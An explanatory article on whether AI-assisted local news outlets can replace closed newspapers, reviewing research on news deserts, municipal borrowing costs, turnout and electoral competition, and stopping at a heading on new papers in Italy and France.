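# Can AI-assisted local reporting restore the accountability lost when newspapers close?

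## Newspaper closures and the argument for replacing newspapers with AI

Local newspapers have traditionally done most of the reporting on town, county and school government in the United States, but they have been closing for two decades. Economists and political scientists have linked the closures to higher public borrowing costs, lower turnout, less competition for office and more corruption cases. Companies and individuals are now starting local outlets in which artificial intelligence (AI) does most of the work, and the founder of one such company says he wants to replace the closed papers. Whether that can work depends equally on what AI can write and on why newspapers mattered to local government.

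### The state of local news in 2026

The usual source for the numbers is the Local News Initiative, a research program at Northwestern University's Medill journalism school that publishes a yearly count of American news outlets. Medill calls a county a *news desert* if it has no locally based source of professional news. *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026), a podcast that accompanied the latest count, put the number of news deserts at 238, or about one in thirteen of the country's 3,144 counties. That was 26 more than a year earlier. *The State of Local News 2025* (Metzger, 2025) had reported a rise of only six, from 206 to 212.

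The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) counts 170 newspaper closures between July 2025 and August 2026, nearly three a week. Thirty were in Illinois. Most were small papers. Independent owners who were barely breaking even faced shrinking revenue and a rise of nearly 18% in the price of newsprint, and some who wanted to retire found no buyer. About 5,400 newspapers remain, 40% fewer than in 2004. Nearly 900 of these are dailies, which Medill defines as papers published at least three times a week. In the past year 75 new outlets opened, but mostly not in the places that lost newspapers. In 2025 Metzger found more than 90% of digital-only local news sites in metropolitan counties, while almost 80% of news deserts were predominantly rural.

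A county can also keep its newspaper and still have no reporter at council meetings. The *Southern Illinoisan*, a regional paper in Marion, Illinois, has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Some researchers therefore count journalists instead of outlets. Rebuild Local News, which campaigns for public support of local journalism, reports in *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* that 70% of counties are severely undercovered by such a measure. It produced the index with Muck Rack, a media database company.

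Medill's rules for what counts as local news affect whether an AI outlet could take a county off the list. For newspapers, the researchers read several editions to see whether the paper covers meetings of bodies such as the school board and the county commission. For networks of websites, they leave out news aggregators and "AI-generated content farms" and look for original, reported stories. A site that only rewrites other people's articles therefore fails, but the 2025 rules do not settle whether a site counts if its software drafts original accounts of meetings that no one else attended.

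### What a daily newspaper did at city hall

A daily newspaper of any size usually assigned a reporter to city hall. The reporter read the agenda before the council met, sat through the meeting, and knew the clerk, the union representative and the councillor who had lost the last vote. Most of the resulting stories covered routine business, such as a rezoning, a paving contract or a new fire chief. But a reporter who wrote about the paving contract in March could learn in June that the winning bidder was the mayor's brother-in-law, phone both men, request the rival bids under the state's open-records law and publish the findings.

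This kind of reporting, which lets other people judge and sanction those who hold public power, is called *accountability reporting*. The newspaper itself could not punish officials, but voters, prosecutors, rival candidates and, less obviously, the people who lend towns money could. An *accountability effect* is a measurable change in the behavior of any of these people, or of the officials themselves, caused by the presence or loss of local reporting.

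Towns, counties, school districts and similar bodies borrow from investors by selling *municipal bonds*. A town that needs $20 million for a water plant, for example, sells bonds for that amount, pays the buyers interest each year, and returns their money over the next twenty or thirty years out of taxes or water bills. The interest rate at which a new bond first sells is its *offering yield*. Small differences in yield matter, so the trade measures them in *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage point. Ten extra basis points on $20 million cost the town $20,000 a year for as long as the whole sum is outstanding.

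Investors ask for a higher yield when they think a borrower might not pay, or when they can't easily tell how well it is run. A local newspaper may be one of the cheaper ways to find out. Bonds are also convenient for researchers because every sale has a recorded date and price. Rebuild Local News, a campaign group, estimates that the shortage of local news adds $1.1 billion a year to borrowing costs, but this figure should be treated cautiously until the studies of individual closures are considered.

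### How researchers estimate the effect of a closure

Towns with and without a newspaper differ in many other ways, so we learn little about a newspaper's effect by comparing them. Most of the research therefore uses *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change over time in places affected by an event with the change over the same period in similar, unaffected places.

In an invented example, ten counties lose their daily newspaper in the same year and ten similar counties keep theirs. The average offering yields on the two groups' new bonds are as follows.

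| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties that lost their daily | 4.00% | 3.70% | −0.30 |
| Counties that kept their daily | 3.80% | 3.40% | −0.40 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |

Someone who looked only at the counties that lost their paper would see borrowing get cheaper after the closure. Someone who looked only at the later period would see those counties paying 30 basis points more than the others and might blame the closure for all of it, though 20 of the 30 were there already. Difference-in-differences subtracts both the general fall in interest rates and the old gap:

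effect = (3.70 − 4.00) − (3.40 − 3.80) = +0.10, or 10 basis points.

The calculation depends on the assumption that, without the closures, yields in the first group would also have fallen by 0.40. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the closures, but researchers can look at earlier years. If the gap between the groups had stayed at 20 basis points for five years and then rose to 30, the closure is a plausible cause. If the gap had already gone from 0 to 10 to 20, a move to 30 only continues the pattern. Even a steady gap beforehand can mislead, since a factory might shut in the same year as the newspaper and push up the yield by itself.

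In the econometric studies, a newspaper closure generally means a fall in the number of daily newspapers in an area, which often includes mergers and papers that only stopped printing daily. Most of the papers that have disappeared recently were weeklies, so estimates based on the loss of a daily may not apply to a rural county whose last weekly has just closed.

### AI-staffed micro-newsrooms

The proposed replacement, which may be called an *AI-staffed micro-newsroom*, is a local outlet where AI gathers, drafts and often publishes the news under one human editor, or none. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) looks at examples in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy. One of the more careful is Tucson Daily Brief, which Nicholas De Leon, a senior reporter at *Consumer Reports*, runs in his spare time. His software transcribes the streamed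 audio of a public meeting and drafts a report, and De Leon checks the draft against the transcript, edits it and approves it. This account comes from The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They're Trying to Build* (2026), which is itself the work of an AI journalist under human review. Among the least careful is Daily News, a franchise described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating Local News*. Eleven of its 45 publications have no local editor. Other sites do no reporting. *AI-powered websites summarize, repost local journalism in Harrisonburg and beyond* (Hagi, 2026) and *Michigan's newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others' reporting* (Howard, 2026) describe networks that use AI to rewrite the stories of existing newsrooms.

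### The argument for substitution

Paul Allen, who co-founded the genealogy company Ancestry.com and now runs Daily News, told Columbia Journalism Review that he wanted to "replace the loss of the newspapers with some new mechanism" that would keep the public informed. Many people who have never heard of the company share the hope. The reasoning behind it has four premises:

1. Newspaper closures caused the harm that the studies measured.
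2. The harm came from the loss of reporting, and not from something else about a town that loses its paper.
3. AI-assisted outlets can produce the reporting that mattered.
4. Officials, voters, prosecutors and lenders will respond to that reporting as they did to a newspaper's.

If all four are true, an AI-staffed outlet that opens where a newspaper closed should bring the accountability effects back. If they are only partly true, the shortfalls compound. In the invented counties, losing the daily added 10 basis points. If 8 of those came from lost reporting, the new outlet supplied half of the reporting that lenders had relied on, and lenders gave it half the weight they had given the newspaper, the outlet would reverse only 2 of the 10 points. Real effects may not multiply so neatly, but fairly optimistic assumptions about each step can still produce a small overall effect.

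If towns were already in trouble and that trouble closed their newspapers, the closures did not cause the harm. Newspapers have long earned much of their money from local shops and employers, so a declining town is likely to lose its paper. It is also likely to pay more to borrow, whether or not anyone is reporting on it. In 2025 Metzger put the median household income in news deserts at $61,595, against $77,719 nationally. Difference-in-differences subtracts a constant gap of that sort, but a gap that was already widening when the paper closed would seriously bias the estimate.

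Bad government could also cause newspapers to close. Governments pay newspapers to print public notices, such as those for hearings and calls for bids, and small papers depend on the income. The *Aurelia Star* in Iowa shut in February 2025 after the county's board of supervisors voted not to publish its notices in the paper. The vote may have had nothing to do with the paper's coverage. But if badly run governments are more likely to withdraw their notices, their local papers would be more likely to close.

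Even if newspaper closures caused the harm, the loss of reporting may not be the reason. Newspapers also employed people, carried ads for local firms, published calls for bids that contractors used, and endorsed candidates. Lenders might simply take a closure as bad news about the local economy and charge higher interest rates. If the harm came from these effects instead, a new outlet could cover city hall thoroughly without reducing the harm. One test is whether the harm is larger where the lost paper had covered local government closely. If it isn't, it is hard to blame the missing reporting.

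**Can AI-assisted outlets produce it?** That depends on which part of the reporter's work restrained officials. Software that transcribes meetings can supply a good deal of the regular public record of who voted for what, at least where the council streams its meetings. It can't supply what a reporter learns from phone calls, from a clerk who trusts the reporter, or from a records request that the city resists for three months. When De Leon wrote about whether Costco was coming to Oro Valley, near Tucson, AI helped with the writing, but he questioned the town, the developer and the retailer himself. The premise would also be false of any outlet that only rewrites others' stories, because once an area's last newsroom has closed, there is little local reporting left to rewrite.

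A newspaper story could end a career because enough people read and believed it, and some of them acted. The argument for replacing newspapers with AI assumes that an equally accurate story from an AI outlet would also lead people to act. Readers might distrust it. *The Medill Survey 2026* (Edgerly and Franklin, 2026) found that people in the Chicago area distrust AI news, though they remain strongly interested in local news. Readers might also never see the story. Traffic to local newspapers' own websites has fallen by 50%, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report as shifts in the* (2026). And an official may worry less about a published summary of a meeting than about a reporter who will call again tomorrow. The four groups could also respond differently. A bond analyst in New York may care only that the facts are right, while a voter wants to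 know who is vouching for them.

The premises cover what a new outlet adds but not what it might displace. Tim Regan-Porter, who runs the Colorado Press Association, said in *AI 'newsroom' coming to your town in Colorado?* (Hutchins, 2026) that a clearly labeled digest of public meetings could be useful in a place with very little coverage. The worry is that residents will mistake the digest for complete coverage and see no need to pay for the reporting that is still missing. Economists would call this *crowding out*, in which a cheap substitute takes the money, audience or sense of need that would have supported something fuller. The risk extends to places that still have a newspaper, such as Ouray, Colorado, where Daily News has been offering its franchise although the *Ouray County Plaindealer* already covers the town.

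## Borrowing costs after a newspaper closes

Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) produced the best-known estimate of what a newspaper closure costs taxpayers. In *Financing dies in darkness?*, they compared what American local governments paid to borrow before and after their county lost a daily newspaper. They estimated that borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 basis points, or about $650,000 on an average bond issue, and attributed the increase to the loss of reporters who had been watching the government. If they are right, the first two premises of the argument for substitution hold for at least one group that newspapers informed, the lenders.

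### Data and design

Gao and colleagues listed the 1,596 daily newspapers published in the United States from 1996 to 2015 and assigned each to the county where it was based, 1,266 counties in all. They dropped the other 1,863 counties, which had no daily in those years. They recorded a closure whenever the number of dailies in a county fell from one year to the next, which happened 216 times. The main analysis uses 204 of these closures. It excludes the 12 in counties with four or more dailies, where other papers could keep covering local government.

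They matched the counties to about 350,000 bonds that local governments sold between 1999 and 2015. Most of their analysis uses the *yield spread*, the difference between a bond's yield and the yield on US government debt with the same payment schedule. Municipal bonds trade rarely and their prices react slowly to news, so "after" a closure means at least three years after it.

The raw averages, with bonds from closure counties set against bonds from other counties in the same state and year, look like this:

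| Average offering yield | Before closure | After closure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties that lost a daily | 4.047% | 3.556% | −0.491 |
| Matched counties that did not | 4.062% | 3.526% | −0.536 |
| Difference | −0.015 | +0.030 | +0.045 |

Yields fell everywhere because interest rates were falling, but they fell by 4.5 basis points less where a newspaper had closed.

Bonds also differ in length, size and credit rating, and the mix that a county sells could change over the years. The main estimate therefore comes from a regression that allows for these differences:

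spread = β₁ × Closure + β₂ × PreClosure + bond and county characteristics + state-by-year effects

*Closure* equals 1 for a bond sold in a closure county at least three years after the event, and *PreClosure* equals 1 for a bond sold in such a county before that. The state-by-year effects restrict the comparison to counties in the same state in the same year. Gao and colleagues estimated the coefficient on *Closure* (β₁) at 5.5 basis points and the coefficient on *PreClosure* (β₂) at −0.2. The second estimate means that closure counties had previously paid almost exactly what other counties paid. The difference between the two estimates is an increase of 5.7 basis points. Yields on older bonds that investors trade among themselves rose by 6.4 basis points.

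These numbers are small by bond market standards. Bonds with the top credit rating, Aaa, paid on average 42.2 basis points less than bonds rated Ba1, the highest speculative rating. A newspaper closure raised a county's borrowing costs by about 13% of that difference.

The average also combines two kinds of bond with very different results, each making up about half of the sample. Governments repay *general obligation bonds* from taxes and *revenue bonds* from the income of a particular project, such as a hospital. After a closure, yields rose by 10.6 points on revenue bonds and 2.1 points on general obligation bonds. The smaller increase had a p-value of 0.203, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, so a town that borrows against its taxes may pay nothing extra. The advertised range of 5 to 11 runs from the average for all bonds to the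 figure for revenue bonds.

### Whether local decline explains the increase

The decline of a town's main employer could both close its newspaper and raise its borrowing costs. Gao and colleagues found little sign of this in county averages. Counties that lost a paper had slightly higher income per person than the others ($35,210 against $33,440) and slightly faster job growth. These averages cover the whole period, though, and could hide a bad year just before a closure. The researchers also argue that closures did not depend on the business cycle, since only 57 of the 204 happened in recession years. But only four of the 19 years in which they recorded closures were recession years, so closures averaged about 14 a year in recessions and 10 a year otherwise.

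A better check compares each closure county with a neighboring county of similar population that kept its newspaper. If a regional slump were responsible, yields should rise in both. Yields rose by 6.4 points in the closure counties and did not change significantly in the neighboring ones, a difference of 7.3 points (p = 0.012). The researchers ran this and most of their later tests on revenue bonds, so this difference should be compared with the 10.6 figure, not the 5.5. The comparison accounts well for trouble that affects a whole region, but less well for trouble concentrated in one county, such as the closure of a factory that employed few people in the next.

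They also compared counties with few newspapers and counties with many. Losing one of two papers should matter more than losing one of fourteen, the number in Los Angeles County, whereas economic decline should raise yields in both places. Yields rose by 10.3 points in counties that had three or fewer dailies before the closure and did not rise in those that had four or more. We would expect this difference if reporting mattered, but the second group contains only the 12 closures left out of the main analysis, all in counties with unusually large newspaper markets. Including even a few of these counties can also change the overall result substantially. When the researchers raised the cutoff from three dailies to four, which added some of the 12 closures, the estimate for revenue bonds fell from 9.5 points to 5.0.

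The main regression also partly compares different counties. A county whose paper closed in 2013 has no bonds in the "after" group because the data end in 2015, and one whose paper closed in 1996 has none in the "before" group. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem in a separate test, which follows individual bonds that traded both before and after a closure and compares each with similar bonds elsewhere in the state. Yields on these bonds rose by 11.1 points relative to the comparison group. The sample leaves out bonds that seldom trade, so the figure is probably too high for bonds in general, but the increase itself does not seem to come from a change in the mix of counties.

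The article reports only an average gap in yields for the whole period before the closures, not year-by-year figures. That average is close to zero, which is encouraging, but it cannot show whether the gap was already growing.

### Craigslist as an instrument

Economists sometimes deal with hidden local causes by using an *instrument*, something that makes the event more likely but has no other connection with the outcome. Gao and colleagues used the spread of Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements that opened in one American city after another during the 2000s. Classified ads supplied 40% of newspapers' advertising revenue in 2000 (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021, *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*). Craigslist took much of that business whether or not a county was well run. If yields rose where Craigslist had caused newspapers to close, bad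 local government or a weak local economy could not easily explain the rise.

Gao and colleagues first estimated that the arrival of Craigslist within 30 miles raised a county's chance of losing a daily newspaper by 9.6 percentage points. They excluded the cities where Craigslist opened because it had tended to choose prosperous ones. They then related bond yields to the predicted chance of losing a daily and obtained a coefficient of 0.437. Multiplying the two gives 0.096 × 0.437 = 0.042 percentage points, or 4.2 basis points. With a 90-mile radius, the estimate was 6.1 basis points.

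These 4 to 6 points measure the effect of Craigslist's arrival, averaged over all the nearby counties, and in about nine out of ten of those it led to no closure. Gao and colleagues describe them as the effect of closures that Craigslist induced, which makes them look like a close match for the main result. The estimate for a closure itself is the second-stage coefficient, which is 44 basis points at 30 miles and 61 at 90. That is four to six times the main estimate for revenue bonds and more than the whole gap between an Aaa rating and a speculative one. It is hard to believe that losing a newspaper does that much damage to a county's credit.

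Craigslist probably also raised yields in ways other than closing newspapers, in which case it is not a valid instrument for closures. Djourelova and colleagues found that it led papers to cut staff and political coverage, which is one likely way. They followed more than 1,500 dailies from 1995 to 2010 and found that papers cut about 6% of their jobs after Craigslist arrived, while those that had relied heavily on classified ads cut 14%. Politics editors lost their jobs disproportionately, and mentions of local members of Congress fell by around 30%. In the version published in 2025, they again report fewer politics editors and less political coverage at the papers that depended on classifieds. But in the 2021 draft they found no evidence that Craigslist changed the number of newspapers in a county.

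That last result seems to conflict with the 9.6 points, but both could be right because the two studies looked at different places. Djourelova and colleagues concentrated on the counties where Craigslist opened, and Gao and colleagues on the counties around them. However, Djourelova and colleagues compared each county with its own past, whereas Gao and colleagues compared counties near a Craigslist city with others in the same state. The counties near a Craigslist city may have been more likely to lose a paper even without Craigslist.

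If Craigslist raised borrowing costs by shrinking the newsrooms of papers that stayed open, then lenders do care about reporting, which supports the second premise of the argument for substitution. But that would not show how much a closure raises borrowing costs, so the Craigslist test should not count as independent confirmation of the 5.5 points.

### Why lenders might charge more

Gao and colleagues propose two ways a newspaper's closure could raise a government's borrowing costs. Officials may waste more money when nobody is watching, which makes the government a riskier borrower. Lenders may also find it harder to learn how a government is doing and charge higher interest because of the uncertainty, even if officials behave as before. Accurate summaries of budgets and council votes from an AI-staffed outlet might satisfy lenders who lack information, but they will not reduce waste unless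 officials also expect someone to notice it and object.

To test the waste explanation, the researchers first looked at county finances. After a closure, the county government's share of all wages paid in the county was 1.3 percentage points higher than in counties without a closure, and there were about four more government employees for every 1,000 residents. Per resident, taxes were about $85 higher and the deficit about $53 higher.

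These figures are weaker evidence than the bond results. Their regressions have no equivalent of the *PreClosure* term, so they do not subtract differences that existed before the newspaper closed. A county that had always had a large public payroll would count as evidence of waste if it later lost its paper. The government's share of wages also rises when private employers cut jobs, even if the government does nothing. Extra staff may also be providing extra services.

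Two findings about how governments borrowed are harder to explain away. The first concerns *advance refunding*, in which a government sells new bonds to replace old ones that it may not yet repay. Earlier research that Gao and colleagues cite found that 85% of these transactions lose money for the government. After a newspaper closed, the yearly chance that a county's government would advance refund a given bond rose by 0.42 percentage points, from a usual level of about 3%. Governments also became more likely to sell bonds through a deal negotiated with one underwriter, which generally costs more than inviting competing bids. This likelihood rose by 2.8 percentage points compared with the same counties' earlier practice.

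Municipal bonds trade through dealers rather than on a central exchange, so two investors can pay noticeably different prices for the same bond within days of each other. A wider scatter of prices suggests that buyers know less about what the bond is worth. In the 90 days after a new bond went on sale, the scatter was about $0.027 greater, or roughly 5% of the $0.508 average, in counties that had lost a paper.

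Yields also rose more on riskier bonds. They rose by 6.0 points on uninsured bonds and by 3.6 on bonds for which an insurer had promised to pay if the government did not. Before 2008, when the insurers were still sound, the rise on insured bonds was only 1.8 points and not statistically significant. Bonds with the highest rating showed no increase. These comparisons show that lenders became more worried about repayment, but not why, because a declining local economy would also hurt the riskier bonds most.

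Gao and colleagues come closer to the role of reporting by comparing states according to how far the capital is from the main population centers. Previous research had found worse government in states with remote capitals, apparently because citizens and journalists watch it less closely. A closure raised yields by 12.3 points in those states and 5.5 in the others (p = 0.027 for the difference), as one would expect if newspapers matter more where other checks are weak. The closed papers had also covered local government. In the years before they began to shrink, they published on average about 150 articles a year that mentioned a budget together with the government, the mayor or the city council, compared with about 750 on football. The researchers did not examine whether yields rose more where the closed paper had published more of this coverage, which would have been the most direct test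 of the second premise.

### What counted as a closure

Most of the 296 newspapers that dropped out of the data did not close. Of these, 152 had only cut back to fewer than four issues a week, and some of them would still be dailies by Medill's looser definition. Another 59 merged to form a new paper, 68 closed or merged into an existing one, and 17 left for other or unknown reasons.

Gao and colleagues defend the broad definition by arguing that papers that reduced their print days often cut local coverage too, and they say that leaving such papers out does not significantly change the main results. After closures that resulted from mergers, in which most of the reporters had probably kept their jobs, yields rose by 3.2 points, which was not statistically significant. After other closures, they rose by 8.3. This is some of the better evidence that reporters are what matters, since a merger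 also removes a newspaper but leaves much of its newsroom in place. It would be stronger if the researchers had reported a test of the difference between the two figures.

Counting newspapers also misses reporting that disappears while the newspaper survives. *Local Journalism under Private Equity Ownership*, a working paper on dailies bought by investment firms, found that these dailies were less likely to close but employed fewer reporters and editors and shifted their coverage away from local government. A county with such a newspaper is in the bond study's comparison group even though it has lost much of the reporting that a closure would remove. This would make the measured effect of a closure too small.

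The bond results are probably less precise than reported. Suppose a county sells 400 bonds in the years after its newspaper closes, and a hospital there loses money throughout. The hospital's troubles may raise the yields on many of those bonds at once, so the bonds are not 400 separate pieces of evidence. Gao and colleagues allowed for similarities among bonds from the same issue and among bonds sold in the same month, but not among all of a county's bonds over the years. Because each closure affected a whole county, this probably makes the p-values too low. The main result's p-value could rise a good deal and still be significant. The comparison with neighboring counties, at p = 0.012, has less room, and the sample of only 204 closures limits how precise any corrected estimate could be.

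No independent team seems to have repeated the bond analysis. The nearest support is a 2025 study by Ma, Stice, Stice and Zhang, which found that banks charged companies roughly 30 basis points more after local newspapers closed. Nobody appears to have extended the municipal data beyond 2015, although many more newspapers have closed since then.

Taken together, the tests make it likely that losing a daily newspaper raised borrowing costs on revenue bonds, by perhaps 5 to 10 basis points. It is reasonable to attribute the increase to lost reporting, but the evidence for this is indirect. The study does not establish any effect on general obligation bonds.

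### The $650,000 figure

The cost per bond issue comes from a footnote. Gao and colleagues took the average size of an issue, about $65 million, and multiplied it by 10 basis points and by ten years:

$65,000,000 × 0.0010 × 10 = $650,000

The ten years are the bonds' average *duration*, the average wait for their payments, weighted by what each payment is worth today. The average time to final repayment is longer, about 13 years. Using duration makes the result roughly the present value of all the extra interest.

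The 10 basis points are close to the estimate for revenue bonds, while the $65 million is an average for bonds of every kind. With the study's estimate for all bonds the cost is

$65,000,000 × 0.00055 × 10 = $357,500.

Few small towns borrow $65 million at a time. For a town that sells $5 million of bonds, an extra 5.5 basis points of interest comes to $2,750 a year, or $27,500 over ten years. A county would need about $109 million of outstanding debt for the extra interest to equal a reporter's salary of $60,000 a year.

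### The $1.1 billion estimate

The national figure comes from Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, which the group's research director, Matthew Baker, wrote with Dermot Murphy, one of the three researchers behind the 2020 study. According to Poynter (2026), a journalism institute, Baker approached Murphy late in 2025 about updating the work. They did not estimate the effect of closures again. They applied the old estimate to new figures for borrowing, state by state:

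extra cost per year = bonds sold in 2025 × share of residents in counties with no listed newspaper × 11 × 0.00086

The 11 is the average life of a bond in years, so a state that borrows the same amount every year is paying interest on about 11 years' worth of bonds at any time. The 0.00086 is a premium of 8.6 basis points. Colorado, for example, sold $13.89 billion of bonds in 2025, and 31.5% of its people live in counties with no listed paper. Multiplying those two figures by 11 and 0.00086 gives an extra cost of about $41 million a year. The total across the states is $1.1 billion a year.

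The premium is a weighted average of 11 points for revenue bonds, which make up 60% of borrowing, and 5 points for general obligation bonds, which make up the rest. But the 2020 study found a premium of 2.1 points for general obligation bonds, and 5 points is closer to the 5.5 it found for all bonds together. Using 2.1 points for general obligation bonds lowers the average to 7.4 points and the total to about $950 million. Using 5.5 points for all borrowing lowers the total to about $700 million.

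A bigger assumption concerns which counties pay the premium. Baker and Murphy call about 2,000 counties news deserts, many times more than Medill does, because they counted only papers listed in the yearbooks that the 2020 study used. A county with a good weekly or a local news website therefore counts as a desert. So does a suburb whose residents read the daily published in the next county, which may partly explain why more than half of Maryland's population appears to live in a news desert. The 2020 study compared counties that lost a daily with counties that kept one, and excluded the 1,863 that had no daily at any point in the period. Those counties must make up most of the 2,000. The study did not examine whether they pay more to borrow than they would with a newspaper.

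The formula also spreads each state's borrowing evenly over its population, and Baker and Murphy describe no step that removes state government bonds, which the 2020 study excluded. They acknowledge several of the simplifications and argue that $1.1 billion should be seen as a minimum, since it omits the costs of corruption and lower voter participation, and newspapers have kept closing. They also concede that newer digital outlets may have taken over some of the watchdog role. The figure is better read as an illustration of scale, and the true cost could be a small fraction of it if the premium does not apply to counties that never had a daily.

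Rebuild Local News uses the estimate to argue for subsidies. Baker and Murphy calculate that $900 million a year would pay for 15,000 reporters and return 22% if it removed the whole $1.1 billion of extra interest. If the extra interest were $700 million, the program would cost more than it saved on borrowing, though it might be worth having for other reasons. The calculation also assumes that new reporters would undo the effects of the closures. The only evidence on this in the 2020 study is a footnote about the 42 counties that gained a newspaper. Their yields fell by about one basis point, which was not statistically different from zero. Gao and colleagues were not surprised, because the new papers were small and most of the closed ones had been in their communities for decades.

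## Turnout and competition for office

Voters can replace the mayor of a badly run town only if somebody else runs. Researchers have studied whether fewer people vote or run for office in places that lost newspapers or newsroom staff. They have also studied places that gained a newspaper, which is closer to what would happen if an AI-staffed outlet opened.

### American dailies from 1869 to 2004

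Campaigners often say that one more newspaper raises turnout by about 0.3 percentage points. The figure comes from *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2011), which used old newspaper directories to count daily papers in American counties from 1869 to 2004. Between consecutive presidential elections, the number of dailies in a county rose in about 3,900 cases and fell in about 3,300. The paper used difference-in-differences, with other counties in the same state as the comparison group.

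Papers tended to open in growing towns, and newcomers vote less than settled residents, so turnout was often already falling when a paper arrived. This hides part of a newspaper's effect. When Gentzkow and colleagues adjusted for population and other local characteristics, their estimate rose from 0.26 to 0.34 percentage points. They also found that turnout did not rise with the arrival of commercial, financial and legal dailies, which opened for the same economic reasons but carried little political news.

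Most of the gain came from a county's first daily, which raised turnout by 1.0 percentage point. A second or third daily had no consistent effect. The first daily also raised the share of eligible voters who read a daily by 25 percentage points, so about four more people voted for every hundred new readers (1.0 ÷ 25 = 0.04).

In a town with 10,000 eligible voters, 0.3 points is 30 votes and a full point is 100. For comparison, an average rainy election day lowers turnout by about 0.12 points, or 12 votes. Thirty votes could decide a close council race, but an effect that small is hard to detect. Even the full-point effect of a first paper was only 8% of the standard deviation of the change in turnout between presidential elections, so a test of new outlets would need a very large number of towns.

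The 0.3 and 1.0 figures both cover 1868 to 1928, when voters had few other sources of political news. Gentzkow and colleagues also estimated the effect of a first daily newspaper in later periods, using a somewhat wider set of counties. The table gives their estimates in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the standard errors.

| Effect of a first daily on turnout | Presidential | Congressional, presidential years | Congressional, other years |
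|---|---|---|---|
| 1868–1928 | 0.84 ± 0.53 | 0.70 ± 0.59 | 1.10 ± 0.61 |
| 1932–1952 (radio) | 0.54 ± 0.63 | 0.42 ± 0.82 | 0.51 ± 0.84 |
| 1956 onward (television) | 0.10 ± 0.41 | 0.64 ± 1.06 | 0.70 ± 0.82 |

By the television period, newspapers' effect on presidential turnout had almost vanished. The estimated effect on congressional turnout stayed about as large as before, so Gentzkow and colleagues describe it as lasting. But the margins of error for the congressional estimates include zero, and the congressional data end in 1990, before most households had the internet.

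The pattern is still plausible, because television covers presidents far more than it covers members of Congress. Gentzkow and colleagues cite an earlier study of a 1992 newspaper strike in Pittsburgh, which found that voters knew less about the congressional campaign during the strike but no less about the presidential one. By the same logic, newspapers should matter even more in elections for mayor and council, which television covers least, but this can't be confirmed because the data include no municipal elections.

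Gentzkow and colleagues found no sign that openings and closings had effects of different sizes, which gives some support to the hope that a new outlet could undo a closure. But the new dailies of that era found readers quickly, selling 87% of their lifetime average circulation in their first year. Suppose an AI-staffed outlet in the town of 10,000 attracts 200 eligible voters who had been reading no local news. Even if they responded as newspaper readers did, with four new voters per hundred readers, the outlet would add only eight votes.

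### The end of the *Cincinnati Post*

Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido (2009), in *Do Newspapers Matter?*, studied municipal elections directly, using a newspaper closure that is unusually hard to attribute to local decline. In 1977 the *Cincinnati Post* and its rival, the *Enquirer*, agreed to share printing, advertising sales and delivery until December 31, 2007. The *Enquirer*'s owner announced in 2004 that it would not renew the agreement, and the *Post* published its last edition on the day the agreement ended. The owners had picked that date thirty years earlier, so a local slump in 2007 could not have determined it. A sudden boom might have persuaded the *Post*'s owner to keep it open, but that is a weaker objection than those that apply to most closures.

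The researchers studied 48 towns and suburbs in northern Kentucky, where the *Post* had published more than 80% of the two papers' local stories. They compared what happened after the closure in towns that had relied on the *Post* more and towns that had relied on it less. These towns elect their councils on the same day as Congress or the president, so the researchers estimated how many people had filled in the local part of the ballot.

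In the estimates that give larger towns more weight, local politics became less competitive where the *Post* had provided more of the coverage. Where its share had been one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points), incumbents' share of council seats rose by an extra 16 to 19 points, about one fewer candidate ran for every ten seats, and each candidate spent about $500 less. The number of local voters was 1% to 8% lower, depending on the method.

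Those effects are suspiciously large for a ten-point difference in coverage. *Do Newspapers Matter?* (Clement, 2011), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports a later calculation that a town that had got all its coverage from the *Post* would lose 59% to 92% of its voters, compared with a town that had got none from it. The *Post*'s share was at least 55% in every town in the sample in 2004, so the calculation extends the trend far beyond the data. The average number of local voters per town actually rose from 1,610 in 2004 to 1,700 in 2008, a year of unusually high turnout.

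Even the direction of some results depends on how towns are weighted. When Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido counted every town equally, the closure no longer appeared to help incumbents or reduce the number of candidates. Towns with about 200 adults or fewer caused the reversal. The researchers suggest that people there know the candidates personally and don't need a newspaper to learn about them. This explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the results. All twelve turnout estimates pointed to a decline, but only one was statistically significant.

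Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido followed the towns through 2010 in a later version of the paper. They found that turnout was still lower nearly three years after the closure, while the other effects had faded, but they call their findings statistically imprecise. The effects appeared even though the *Enquirer* wrote more about the *Post*'s former strongholds, at least for a time. If the effects are real, the *Enquirer*'s professional newsroom did not fully make up for the loss of the *Post*.

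### Smaller newsrooms in California

Most American newspapers cut reporters long before they close. Rubado and Jennings (2019), in *Political Consequences of the Endangered Local Watchdog*, matched staffing at 11 California dailies to 246 mayoral elections in 46 cities between 1994 and 2014. Where a newspaper had cut more staff, fewer candidates ran in the elections that followed, winners had larger margins, and more incumbents faced no opponent. Rubado and Jennings describe their evidence on turnout as only suggestive.

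These newsrooms employed 91.7 people on average in the late 1990s and 38.4 in 2011–14. But the 246 elections are far from independent tests because they involve only 11 newspapers. Newsrooms across the country shrank most between 2008 and 2010, when the recession was also changing city politics. Two of the papers' home cities, Vallejo and Stockton, had filed for bankruptcy by 2012. Jennings and Rubado acknowledge in *Newspaper Decline and the Effect on Local Government Coverage* (2019) that their analysis relied heavily on correlation.

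For that report they interviewed 11 journalists from eight of the papers, and held back their own findings until late in each conversation. The journalists said that reporters who had once covered only city hall now also covered the county, the courts and crime, and that outlying towns had lost most of their coverage. Reporters also tended to write about council decisions after they were made, instead of while they were still under discussion, as they had before. This could explain why fewer people ran for mayor, since someone who might have organized against a proposal would learn of it too late. An outlet that reads every agenda and transcribes every meeting could plausibly help if it published before the vote.

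### New papers in Italy and France

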